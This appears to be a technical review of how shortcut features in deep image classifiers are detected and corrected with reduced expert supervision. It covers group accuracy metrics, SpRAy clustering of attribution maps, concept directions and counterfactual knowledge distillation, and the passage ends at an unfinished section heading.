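# Reducing human supervision in finding and correcting shortcut features in deep classifiers

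## Shortcut features and the person in the debugging loop

A deep classifier is a many-layered neural network that learns from labelled examples to assign new inputs to classes. Training usually does not specify which property of the input should decide the class. If an irrelevant property, such as a watermark, a scanner's colour cast or the scenery behind an animal, is correlated with the label in the training data, the network can come to depend on it. It then scores well in testing but fails once the correlation no longer holds. Researchers call such a property a shortcut feature. Finding shortcut features and correcting the classifiers that use them still requires human experts at several points, and researchers are looking for ways to reduce the experts' work.

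A real case comes from toxicology. To learn whether a chemical harms the formation of egg cells, toxicologists compare the ovaries of female rats born to treated and untreated mothers. They count the follicles, the small structures that each hold an egg cell, at different stages of maturity. Counting from microscope images takes a long time, so Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, assembled 1,507 images for training a classifier to recognise the stage. A primordial follicle has a single flattened layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell. A growing follicle has at least one layer more. The layers decide the class, but growing follicles also tend to be larger:

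| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A rule that classified follicles by size alone, calling every small one primordial and every large one growing, would label 1,235 of the 1,507 images (82%) correctly without using the cell layers. It would mislabel every large primordial follicle and every small growing one. This could matter a good deal in a toxicity test, because a chemical that only stunted follicles would look like one that held back their development.

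### Terms

The link between follicle size and stage is a spurious correlation, meaning a correlation in the data between the label and a feature irrelevant to the intended task. The task feature, which should decide the label, is the number of cell layers. A shortcut feature is one that is spuriously correlated with the label in the training data and that the classifier uses. Size is therefore a shortcut feature only if a classifier relies on it, but the spurious correlation exists either way.

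*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, separates correlation from use in the same way and adds that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. It also distinguishes two origins of these correlations. Some exist in nature. Size and stage go together in living animals, for example, so accurate photographs of follicles will show the correlation. Others come from how someone collected the pictures, as when a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of one class. In both cases, whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what people want the classifier to do, which may not be clear from the images and labels alone. Many papers call a shortcut feature a confounder, spurious feature or Clever Hans feature. The last is named after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading the faces of the people asking them.

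A group consists of all examples that share both a class and a value of the shortcut feature. The follicle images form four groups, one for each cell of the table above. The large primordial and the small growing follicles are minority groups, in which the usual correlation between size and class does not hold. A group label records which group an example belongs to. Every training set comes with class labels but usually not group labels, because people have to know about the shortcut feature before they can record it.

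With group labels in hand, an engineer can compute two scores that ordinary accuracy conceals. Average group accuracy (AGA) is the mean of the accuracies in the separate groups, each counted equally:

$$\mathrm{AGA} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mathrm{Acc}_1 + \mathrm{Acc}_2 + \mathrm{Acc}_3 + \mathrm{Acc}_4\right)$$

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of the four group accuracies. Suppose two classifiers are tested on 1,000 images, split into groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490. One uses only the shortcut feature, and the other uses only the task feature, which it identifies correctly nine times out of ten.

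| Group | Images | Correct, shortcut only | Correct, task feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, usual shortcut value | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| Class A, unusual shortcut value | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Class B, unusual shortcut value | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Class B, usual shortcut value | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| Overall accuracy | | 98% | 90% |
| AGA | | 50% | 90% |
| WGA | | 0% | 90% |

An engineer who chose by overall accuracy would pick the first classifier, whose AGA is no better than a coin toss.

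### Why held-out images do not reveal the shortcut

Engineers check classifiers on validation images that were not used in training. But they usually get these images by splitting one collection at random, which keeps the groups in roughly the same proportions. Two hundred validation images from the source above would contain about 98, 2, 2 and 98 from the four groups, and the shortcut-only classifier would misclassify about four images.

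In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network to tell dark squares from bright ones in artificial images where the background brightness matched the class in 98% of cases. The network scored 97.5% on the validation set, but only 51.1% on a test set with equal groups, where its worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 1.8%. Training accuracy didn't reveal the shortcut either. It was 100% in every group because the network had memorised the few minority images in its training set.

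Their result on tissue images is perhaps more worrying, since hospitals could plausibly produce such data. The network had to detect breast cancer metastases in slides from two hospitals whose images differ in colour, one pinkish and one more purple. Nearly all the cancerous tissue came from one hospital. The network got 99.0% of the validation images right (two errors in 200), but only 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size. Only someone with group labels or slides from elsewhere could have seen how badly it would do.

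### Why training favours simple features

Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training examples. The network can learn any rule that lowers this loss, and in the example above the shortcut feature already classifies 980 of the 1,000 images correctly. This explains why a network can learn a shortcut, but does not yet explain why networks so often do so when a good task feature is also present.

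One reason networks learn shortcuts is that they tend to rely on whichever predictive feature is simplest. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reported an extreme version of this on artificial data containing one simple feature and several complex ones that predicted the label equally well. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features left it perfect. The networks had ignored the complex features entirely, and increasing the number of them did not change that.

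A theorem in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows how this can happen during training. It concerns a two-layer network whose inputs are long strings of plus and minus ones. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither is useful alone. The third entry is the shortcut, which by itself matches the label in all but a small minority of examples. Under stochastic gradient descent, the network's weight on the third entry grows exponentially fast and soon dominates. By then the network classifies the majority examples so confidently that they contribute little to further updates, and learning slows while the task feature is still weak. If the minority share shrinks quickly enough as the inputs get longer, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0, even when there is enough data to learn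 the task feature without the shortcut present.

The theorem applies to a toy setting and covers only very strong correlations. For correlations of fixed strength, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the task feature but also keeps the shortcut. Correcting a network that already contains the task feature may only require changing how it weighs its features.

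Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, approach the same preference through the amount of data. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Describing the labels with a rule costs

$$L + N \cdot D$$

bits, where $L$ is the length of the rule itself, $N$ the number of examples and $D$ the extra bits per label that the rule's mistakes cost. A shortcut rule has a small $L$ and a larger $D$, and a task rule the reverse. The task rule becomes the cheaper one only when

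$$N > \frac{L_{\text{task}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{task}}}.$$

In the example of 1,000 images, a shortcut that is right 98% of the time requires about 0.14 extra bits per label, or 141 bits in all. A flawless task rule would give a shorter total description only if the rule itself took fewer than 141 bits more to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut were right 90% of the time, this limit would be 469 bits. Rarer exceptions and smaller datasets both lower the limit, which favours the shortcut.

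On coloured handwritten digits, where colour was the shortcut and shape was the task feature, Marty and colleagues found that real networks switched features largely as the formula predicts. Their account also implies that collecting more data will not always solve the problem. Beyond a certain amount of data, a network can learn complicated features specific to the places the data came from, and these may also fail elsewhere.

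The simplicity of the shortcut seems to matter in ordinary photographs as well. Delzer and Bender trained one network to recognise smiles in portraits where the opacity of a watermark correlated with smiling, and another, with the same group sizes, to recognise blond hair where gender correlated with hair colour. The first network reached an AGA of 51.3% and the second 72.7%. This fits the idea that gender, which combines many facial cues, is harder to exploit than a watermark. But hair colour is probably also easier to learn than a smile, so the type of shortcut may not explain the whole difference.

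### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most proposals for correcting classifiers are tested on the same two image collections. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) first used them to test group accuracy in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) includes both among the eight benchmarks it examines.

In the Waterbirds dataset, the classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut feature is the background. Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

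CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the shortcut feature is gender. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that the training data is 44% dark-haired women, 41% dark-haired men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men. About a quarter of the women are blond but only about 2% of the men, so gender predicts hair colour much more reliably for men than for women.

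Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on each dataset, and both networks were much less accurate on their worst group than on average. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 60.0%. On CelebA, average accuracy was 94.8% and WGA was 41.1%.

Tuning a classifier is easier on Waterbirds than it would be on real data. Because Sagawa and colleagues controlled how the images were made, they could give the validation set equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water. They noted that a typical validation set would be as skewed as the training set, which would make tuning harder and noisier. CelebA's validation set is skewed, but the dataset is large, with 1,387 blond men in the training data alone. A laboratory with a thousand images has neither a balanced validation set nor that much data.

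### The debugging loop

Removing a shortcut feature takes several steps, which engineers may have to repeat. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for medical classifiers that reveals a suspected bias, models it, then revises and re-evaluates the classifier. The expert's work is easier to see if the process is divided into five steps, with judging suspects and labelling examples counted separately.

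1. Find suspects. Software can search for images on which the classifier behaves unusually, or for unusual parts of the network. A person still has to choose the settings and look through what comes out.
2. Judge them. An unusual pattern may be a shortcut, or it may be sound medical reasoning that the classifier rarely needs. In skin images, for instance, band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions, and a classifier can learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Software can show that the band-aid matters to the classifier. It takes someone who knows dermatology to say that it should not.
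3. Label examples. Most correction methods need to know which images contain the shortcut feature, and somebody has to mark them. Pahde and colleagues regard this labelling as a substantial burden on domain experts. They lighten it by ranking images according to how strongly the network registers the feature, so that annotators see the likeliest ones first.
4. Correct the classifier. Once an engineer has group labels, most methods run without further help from the expert. Methods that ask for a verdict on newly generated images are the exception.
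5. Accept the result. Someone must decide whether the corrected classifier is good enough to use or whether to start again. AGA and WGA would inform that decision, but computing them takes group labels on the validation images too.

A mistake early in the loop affects the later steps. If the expert wrongly labels a task feature as a shortcut in the second step, a correction that works as intended will make the classifier worse.

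### A comparison under scarce data

Delzer and Bender tested how correction methods perform when minority images are very rare, as they often are in medicine. They used five datasets, each with two classes and one known shortcut feature.

| Dataset | Task feature | Shortcut feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether the person smiles | Opacity of an added watermark |
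| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of metastasis in the tissue | Hospital's colour cast |
| Follicles | Layers of granulosa cells | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of every dataset except Follicles, which they used as it was, for a total of nine. Each of the eight constructed versions has 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the groups have 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, as in the worked example. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly into 250 and 250 and the other into 490 and 10, which resembles the lopsided pattern of the full CelebA data. Each minority group of 10 has 8 images for training and 2 for validation. The test sets are much larger, from 1,600 images for Squares to over 20,000 for CelebA Blond.

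On each version Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, from scratch and kept the state with the highest validation accuracy. They then applied five correction methods to the same flawed network:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal groups.
- Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst.
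- P-ClArC looks for a concept direction (CAV), a direction in the network's internal activations that stands for one concept, here the shortcut feature. It then removes that component from every image's activations.
- RR-ClArC uses the same kind of direction but trains the network further, with a penalty for responding to it.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates counterfactual images, which differ from the originals just enough to change the classifier's decision, and has a teacher judge whether the class has really changed.

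The first four methods need group labels. Delzer and Bender ran them once with the true labels and, where they could get usable labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), again with those. SpRAy clusters heatmaps of the classifier's decisions for a person to interpret. CFKD needs no group labels, but it does need the teacher, which in practice would be a human expert. For the experiments, Delzer and Bender used an oracle teacher, a model that had learned the same task from data without the spurious correlation. This makes the study repeatable, but it does not show that the expert is dispensable, since anyone who had such data could train the classifier on it.

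The comparison covers one network design, two-class image problems and a single designated shortcut at a time, and Delzer and Bender present its results as practical trends rather than a firm ranking. But every method required an expert, either to interpret SpRAy's output or to act as CFKD's teacher. Delzer and Bender therefore list developing methods that "detect and correct biases with minimal human supervision" as an open problem.

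## Reading explanations to find shortcuts

An engineer who suspects that a classifier uses a shortcut, but doesn't know which one, can start by looking at explanations of the classifier's decisions. Software can mark the parts of an image that contributed to a decision, and a person who sees enough of these markings may notice that an irrelevant part keeps coming up. But if the shortcut is a watermark that appears on only one image in fifty, the person may have to look through many explanations to notice it. Researchers have therefore tried to reduce how much the person has to read.

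### Attribution maps

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a common way to compute an attribution map, the heatmap of how much each part of an input contributed to the output. LRP starts from the network's score for a class and distributes that score backwards, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. A neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the neurons below it in proportion to what each of them contributed to its input:

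$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. If a neuron has relevance 6 and the two neurons below it contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. No relevance is lost, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score.

A pixel can also count against a class. In one map from Delzer and Bender, for an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the mouth supported the answer "not smiling" while the watermark counted against it. This map is easy to read because the mouth and the watermark are in different places. But if a map highlights a whole tissue image, the classifier may depend on the shapes of the cells or on the colour of the slide, and the map alone doesn't show which.

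### How SpRAy sorts the maps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced SpRAy, a semi-automated method that groups similar attribution maps. A person can then examine a few groups instead of thousands of single maps. Engineers usually run SpRAy on one class at a time, because otherwise the groups may just reproduce the classes.

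The software first computes a map for every image and shrinks the maps to a small common size. It then builds a similarity graph, in which each map is a point and the link between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ has the strength

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Identical maps have similarity 1, and the setting $\sigma$ controls how fast the similarity falls as maps become more different. The software can keep only the links between near neighbours and set the rest to zero.

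The next step turns the graph into coordinates. Let $S$ be the table of all similarities and $D$ a diagonal matrix with each map's total similarity to the others. The graph Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1}S,$$

and its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues show which maps belong together. Take four maps that form two pairs, with similarity 1 within a pair and 0 between pairs, and ignore each map's similarity to itself. The eigenvalues of $L$ are then 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two eigenvectors for the value 0 can be written as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Reading off one entry from each gives the first two maps the coordinates (1, 0) and the last two (0, 1), so each pair falls on a single point. Real maps are never this tidy, but well-separated groups still produce eigenvalues close to 0, followed by a jump. The position of this jump, called the eigengap, suggests how many groups there are.

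A standard clustering algorithm such as k-means can then divide the points into clusters. A method such as t-SNE or UMAP plots the points in two dimensions, keeping similar maps close together. Finally, a person looks at the images and maps in each cluster, works out what they have in common, and decides whether that is a valid reason for the classification.

In the best-known case, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that one classifier used four strategies to recognize horses, two of which relied on a copyright tag in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

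That classifier was an older type rather than a deep network, and looking at single maps had already exposed the tag, so a second finding is better evidence that the sorting helps. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes of a deep network by hand and noticed nothing wrong with aeroplanes. SpRAy showed large eigengaps for this class, and one of the clusters centred on the padding at the image borders. The network accepted only square images, so software had filled in the edges, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

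### What the person sees

*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) presents tools for this work, including ViRelAy, a web application for the inspection. ViRelAy displays the original images, their attribution maps, the flat plot, the cluster assignments and any extra scores. Users can select points on the plot to see the corresponding images, bookmark findings and share them with colleagues.

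The software leaves much for the engineer to decide. An example pipeline from Anders and colleagues runs k-means with different numbers of clusters, from two to about twenty, and the engineer chooses among the results. There may also be many classes to inspect. The engineer can rank them by how cleanly a straight boundary separates their clusters, since a sharply separate cluster is more likely to reflect a separate strategy. Ranking saves time, but it does not make the remaining clusters easier to judge.

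### SpRAy clusters as group labels

A SpRAy cluster can supply the group labels that most correction methods need. If a person decides that one cluster contains the faces with bold watermarks, every image in it gets that label at once. Delzer and Bender tested the accuracy of such labels on their nine dataset versions, where they knew the true groups.

Each group's accuracy is the share of its images that belonged there. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the groups.

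| Dataset | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 81.8% to 100% | 98.4% to 100% |
| CelebA Smiling | 20.0% to 99.4% | No usable labels |
| CelebA Blond | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17 | Labels for one class only | 64.5% to 99.8% |
| Follicles (one version) | 63.4% to 96.5% | |

The labels for Squares were nearly perfect. Even the 81.8% reflects only two wrong images in a group of 11. Four of the nine versions produced no labels good enough for correction, counting the version of Camelyon17 in which only one class could be labelled. The 20% for CelebA Smiling is for the unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. The cluster for this group had 30 images, including only 6 of the group's 10 true members. A correction method that relied on this cluster would learn mostly from the wrong images, and corrections based on SpRAy labels were usually worse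 than those based on true labels.

Delzer and Bender had expected better results for the watermark because SpRAy had worked so well on the horses. But the horse tag was either present or absent, whereas every face in CelebA Smiling had a watermark that varied only in opacity. Ten images may also be too few and too varied to form a recognisable pattern.

Even these labels took a lot of human work. Delzer and Bender tried four clustering algorithms (k-means, agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN), but only DBSCAN gave usable labels, and only occasionally. They suspect this is because the groups differ so much in size. That would make sense for k-means, which minimises the distances between points and the centre of their cluster. Cutting a group of 490 in two can often reduce these distances more than splitting off 10 unusual images. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the maps, looked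 for separate clumps and drew the cluster boundaries by hand in ViRelAy.

They saw different patterns depending on how they made the plot. UMAP tended to separate the groups more sharply, but it also broke the majority group into several pieces, which could mislead someone who does not know how many strategies to expect. t-SNE often arranged the images in a smooth gradient from one value of the shortcut to the other, with no clear boundary between the groups. They found it best to compare several plots.

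The choice of network layer mattered most. SpRAy can cluster the relevance of neurons inside the network instead of that of pixels, which helps when two features overlap in the image. For the brightness of the background in Squares, a middle layer gave clearer clusters than a late one. The other datasets for which they obtained labels usually needed one of the last two layers. Finding the right layer took trial and error, with a person examining each plot. The look of the attribution maps was not a reliable guide either. Maps that were easy to read often gave poor clusters on CelebA, while maps of lower visual quality worked well on Squares. Clustering seems to work well when the maps within a group resemble each other and differ from those of other groups.

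### Errors or real finds?

Some clusters were clear but had formed around a different feature. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital have a black bar across part of the picture. In the symmetric version, all of these images happened to show healthy tissue. They stood out more than the true minority group, and the clusters followed the bar instead of the colour cast. In CelebA Blond, the plots often grouped the portraits by background colour instead of gender.

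These clusters were useless as labels for hospital or gender, but they may have been useful to an engineer looking for unknown shortcuts. The black bar appeared in only one class, so a classifier could have gained from using it. Delzer and Bender think that background colour was also correlated with hair colour in their small sample.

However, an unusual attribution map does not prove that the classifier uses the unusual feature. A black bar hides tissue that the classifier could otherwise respond to, so the map would probably look different even if the bar had no effect on the decision. Delzer and Bender did not investigate further because they had no true labels for the new groups. An engineer could test whether the bar matters by pasting it onto images of cancerous tissue and checking whether the classifier's answers change, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag.

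The accuracy figures count all such finds as failures, so they may understate SpRAy's value for discovering shortcuts that nobody suspected. But the test also favored SpRAy, because Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut they were looking for and could adjust the settings until a matching cluster appeared. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reached the same labels.

### Reveal to Revise

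If clusters are unreliable as labels but useful for spotting shortcuts, an engineer could use them only to find the first few examples of a shortcut and look for the rest another way. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a cycle that makes this possible. It follows much the same steps as the debugging loop, but software also locates the suspected feature within the images.

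The search combined SpRAy with concept relevance propagation (CRP). CRP works like LRP but sends the relevance back only through chosen channels, which are sets of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places. For each channel, software collects the images in which that channel contributed most to the decision and darkens the irrelevant areas. A person can then look at what remains visible and guess what the channel responds to, such as band-aids.

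This second route found a shortcut that SpRAy missed. One of their networks estimated the age of children's bones from X-rays of the hand. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. Because the dataset's images show all hands at a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a younger child's hand, and the network could use the letter's relative size to estimate age. CRP revealed the letter, but no SpRAy cluster corresponded to it. The size of the letter varies gradually, like the opacity of the watermark in CelebA Smiling, which may be why no separate cluster formed.

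Repeating the cycle also gives some evidence about whether a cluster reflects the classifier or just the images. In a network trained on skin images, the images with band-aids formed an isolated SpRAy cluster. Pahde and colleagues then trained the network not to use band-aids, and the share of relevance on the band-aids dropped from 35.0% to 16.8%. The cluster dissolved, although the images were the same. If it had come only from the images' appearance, it should have stayed.

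### Outlier images and outlier neurons

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, the 2025 extension of this framework by Pahde and colleagues, concentrates on finding and labelling suspected shortcuts. It uses four medical datasets and several types of network. The researchers inserted an artefact into each dataset, and the three image datasets already contained others.

| Dataset | Size | Artefacts already present | Inserted artefact |
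|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, skin lesions | 25,331 images | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers, reflections | Black circle as from a microscope, in 20% of melanoma images |
| HyperKvasir, digestive tract | 10,662 images | Insertion tubes | Timestamp, in 10% of images with disease |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 28,878 images | Pacemakers | Extra brightness, in 10% of images with an enlarged heart |
| PTB-XL, heart recordings | 21,837 recordings | None considered | Noise in one lead, in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle |

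The search for outlier images is a form of SpRAy. It compares images by their attribution maps or by the relevance of neurons inside the network. For melanoma, pixel attribution maps were enough to group the images with black circles, which always lie in the same place, but the images with rulers were scattered because a ruler can lie anywhere. When Pahde and colleagues compared the relevance of neurons instead, the ruler images also formed a group.

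The search for outlier neurons compares neurons instead of images. Software records how relevant each neuron was for each image, compares these records for every pair of neurons, and plots neurons with similar records close together. A small group far from the rest may respond to something that has little to do with the disease. In the network for skin lesions, the search found neurons for rulers, white hairs and a bluish tint, among others. The plot does not become more crowded as the dataset grows, because the number of neurons is fixed.

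A person still has to recognise what a neuron responds to, usually from the images that affect it most. Rulers were easy to recognise this way, but extra brightness in X-rays was hard. The neurons that responded to bright X-rays did not stand out as outliers, and their example images did not make the brightness obvious. However, the bright X-rays formed a clear cluster when Pahde and colleagues compared images.

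### Ranking the remaining images

A confirmed cluster gives the expert some examples of a suspected feature, but probably not all of them. To find the others, Pahde and colleagues fit a concept direction (CAV) for the feature. They train a simple linear classifier to separate the activations of images known to contain the artefact from those of other images. The weights $\mathbf{h}$ of this classifier form the direction. Each remaining image $x$, with activations $\mathbf{a}(x)$, then receives a bias score, which is the projection of its activations on the direction:

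$$s_{\text{bias}} = \mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{a}(x)$$

Suppose one neuron responds to both rulers and bright lighting, and a second neuron responds to lighting alone. The direction (1, −1) subtracts the effect of lighting. An image with a ruler has activations (5, 3) and scores 2, while an equally bright image without a ruler has activations (3, 3) and scores 0.

The direction that separates images best is not always the right one for correcting the network. In this example, adding a ruler changes only the first neuron, so the ruler itself corresponds to the direction (1, 0). Removing the component along (1, −1) would disturb the lighting neuron too. An alternative, the pattern direction, avoids this by measuring how the activations vary with the label $t$, which is 1 for images with the artefact and 0 for the others:

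$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\mathbf{a}, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

Pahde and colleagues use the separating direction to rank images and consider the pattern direction better suited to correction. Delzer and Bender add that the examples for either direction should come from a single class. Otherwise the direction also captures the task feature, which is correlated with the shortcut.

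The expert inspects the highest-scoring images that do not yet have the label and corrects the labels where necessary. The software then refits the direction with the new labels, and the process repeats until the labels stop changing. The expert sees only high-scoring images, so if the first examples are unrepresentative, such as band-aids of a single colour, other band-aids may score low and never be inspected.

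Pahde and colleagues measured the ranking by area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and average precision (AP). AUROC is the chance that a random image with the artefact scores higher than a random image without it. AP depends more on the top of the list, where the expert will be looking, and falls quickly if images without the artefact appear there. The table compares the concept direction with the best single neuron on both measures, using one layer of a ResNet50 network, the third of its four blocks.

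| Artefact | Direction, AUROC | Direction, AP | Best neuron, AUROC | Best neuron, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Black circle | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Extra brightness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The row for pacemakers shows why AUROC alone can be misleading. The best neuron has an AUROC of 0.94 but an AP of only 0.20, so an expert going down its list would mostly see X-rays without a pacemaker. The direction does far better in this layer, but in the next block a single neuron beat it, with an AP of 0.95 against 0.77. The layer can matter even more. In another network, VGG16, the direction for pacemakers had an AP of 0.16 in an early layer and 0.87 in a later one.

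These directions came from existing artefact labels, so the figures are probably better than an expert would get from a first direction fitted on a handful of images. But the evaluation also counted some correctly ranked images as mistakes, because the existing labels were incomplete. Some of the highest-scoring "clean" images contained rulers, pacemakers or barely visible ink that earlier annotators had missed.

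### Locating the artefact

The same direction can also show where the artefact is in an image. Pahde and colleagues multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction, then use LRP to trace the result back to the pixels. This gives a heatmap of the artefact alone, which an automatic threshold turns into a mask. Some correction methods need these masks, and an engineer can also use them to cut out an artefact and paste it onto clean images as a test.

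The exact positions of two inserted artefacts, a timestamp and a black circle, were known, so the computed masks could be checked against the true ones. For the timestamp, up to 74% of the relevance fell inside the true area, and the overlap between the two masks (their shared area divided by the total area they cover) reached 0.68. For the black circle, the best figures were 55% and only 0.16, because the networks responded mainly to the circle's edge while the true mask covered the whole dark area. The computed mask may therefore have reasonably represented what the network used, even though it poorly outlined what a person would call the artefact. No mask can capture a change in brightness or colour, because such a change has no location.

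### Why the expert still has to judge

Software can now compute the explanations, plot them, point out outliers, rank the remaining images, refit the direction and draw the masks. People still choose the layer and the other settings, often by eye, and confirm the images at the top of the ranking. These tasks require more patience than medical knowledge, at least for a feature as recognisable as a band-aid. However, Pahde and colleagues leave experts to decide whether the classifier should use a feature.

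An outlier may reflect sound reasoning that the network rarely uses, such as recognising a rare form of a disease by its own visible signs. The bluish tint in the skin images could come from the camera or the lighting, but it could also be medically relevant, since dermatologists regard a blue-white haze over a lesion as a sign of melanoma.

A network can also rely on a shortcut for examples that are not outliers. In the heart recordings, Pahde and colleagues had added noise to half of the examples of one condition. The affected recordings formed a group on the plot, but it did not look unusual, because relying on the noise had become one of the network's normal ways of recognising the condition. To find such cases, they also used prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method that divides a class by the network's typical strategies for recognising it and shows examples of each,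 however common they are. One strategy used the noise and accounted for 50% of the class, matching the share of recordings they had altered.

PCX missed things too, and no single search revealed every artefact clearly:

| Artefact | Comparing images | Comparing neurons | Typical strategies (PCX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in heart recordings | Group, but not an outlier | Outlier | Clear |
| Insertion tube | Group, but not an outlier | Group, but not a clear outlier | Clear |
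| Extra brightness in X-rays | Outlier | Not visible | Clear |
| Pacemaker | Outlier | Outlier | Spread over several strategies |

An engineer who wants to catch both dominant and rare shortcuts therefore has to run several searches and ask the expert to review the classifier's ordinary strategies too. This uses up some of the time that reviewing only outliers was meant to save.

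## Teaching a classifier through counterfactual images and written corrections

A person reading an attribution map still has to guess which property of the highlighted parts mattered. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) computed maps for a network that located and classified rat follicles. The maps did not highlight the layers of granulosa cells, so the network was apparently using something else, but the maps didn't show what. They then trained a classifier on cut-out follicles and generated counterfactual images by altering each follicle until the classifier changed its answer. To change the answer from primordial to growing, the software made the follicle larger.

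The counterfactual images exposed a shortcut that the maps had missed. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) also uses such images as training data, after a teacher has judged them. The teacher needs to know about follicles, but doesn't need to understand neural networks or suspect a particular shortcut beforehand.

### How CFKD works

In CelebA Smiling, the bolder watermarks usually appear on smiling faces. CFKD corrects a classifier that relies on them in five steps.

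1. Train an image generator. Delzer and Bender used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then produce new images like those it learned from. They trained it on the same biased images as the classifier.
2. Generate counterfactuals. Starting from an unsmiling face with a faint watermark, the software alters the image until the classifier answers "smiling".
3. Ask the teacher. If the person in the altered image now smiles, the image is a true counterfactual. If the mouth is the same and only the watermark has become bolder, it is a false counterfactual.
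4. Add the false counterfactuals to the training data with their original label, in this case "not smiling".
5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset. The engineer can then generate new counterfactuals from the corrected classifier and repeat the cycle.

Published descriptions of CFKD differ on the fourth step. In the text of the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues, CFKD adds every counterfactual and gives the true ones their new label, but in the pseudocode it adds only the false ones. The steps above follow the pseudocode, as did Delzer and Bender in their experiments. The 2023 version added both true and false counterfactuals.

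The second step is the most difficult technically. The classifier's gradient gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the score for "smiling" fastest. Following it directly usually produces an adversarial example, an image with faint noise that changes the classifier's answer but means nothing to a person. Sending the gradient through the diffusion model instead keeps the altered image close to realistic photographs.

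Delzer and Bender used a generator of this kind called the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), with three additions. SCE takes its gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier, so the search is less likely to get stuck on meaningless changes. It is designed to alter one feature at a time, which makes the result easier to judge. When it makes several counterfactuals from one image, it also blocks changes it has already used. If the first counterfactual has a bolder watermark, the next must change something else, such as the mouth.

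How much the correction helps can depend heavily on the generator. When Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with three older generators, none improved the classifier for Camelyon17. Its average group accuracy (AGA) was 55.3% before correction, between 48.4% and 55.3% with the older generators, and 78.7% with SCE. On CelebA Smiling, however, one of the older generators did almost as well as SCE.

### Filling the minority groups

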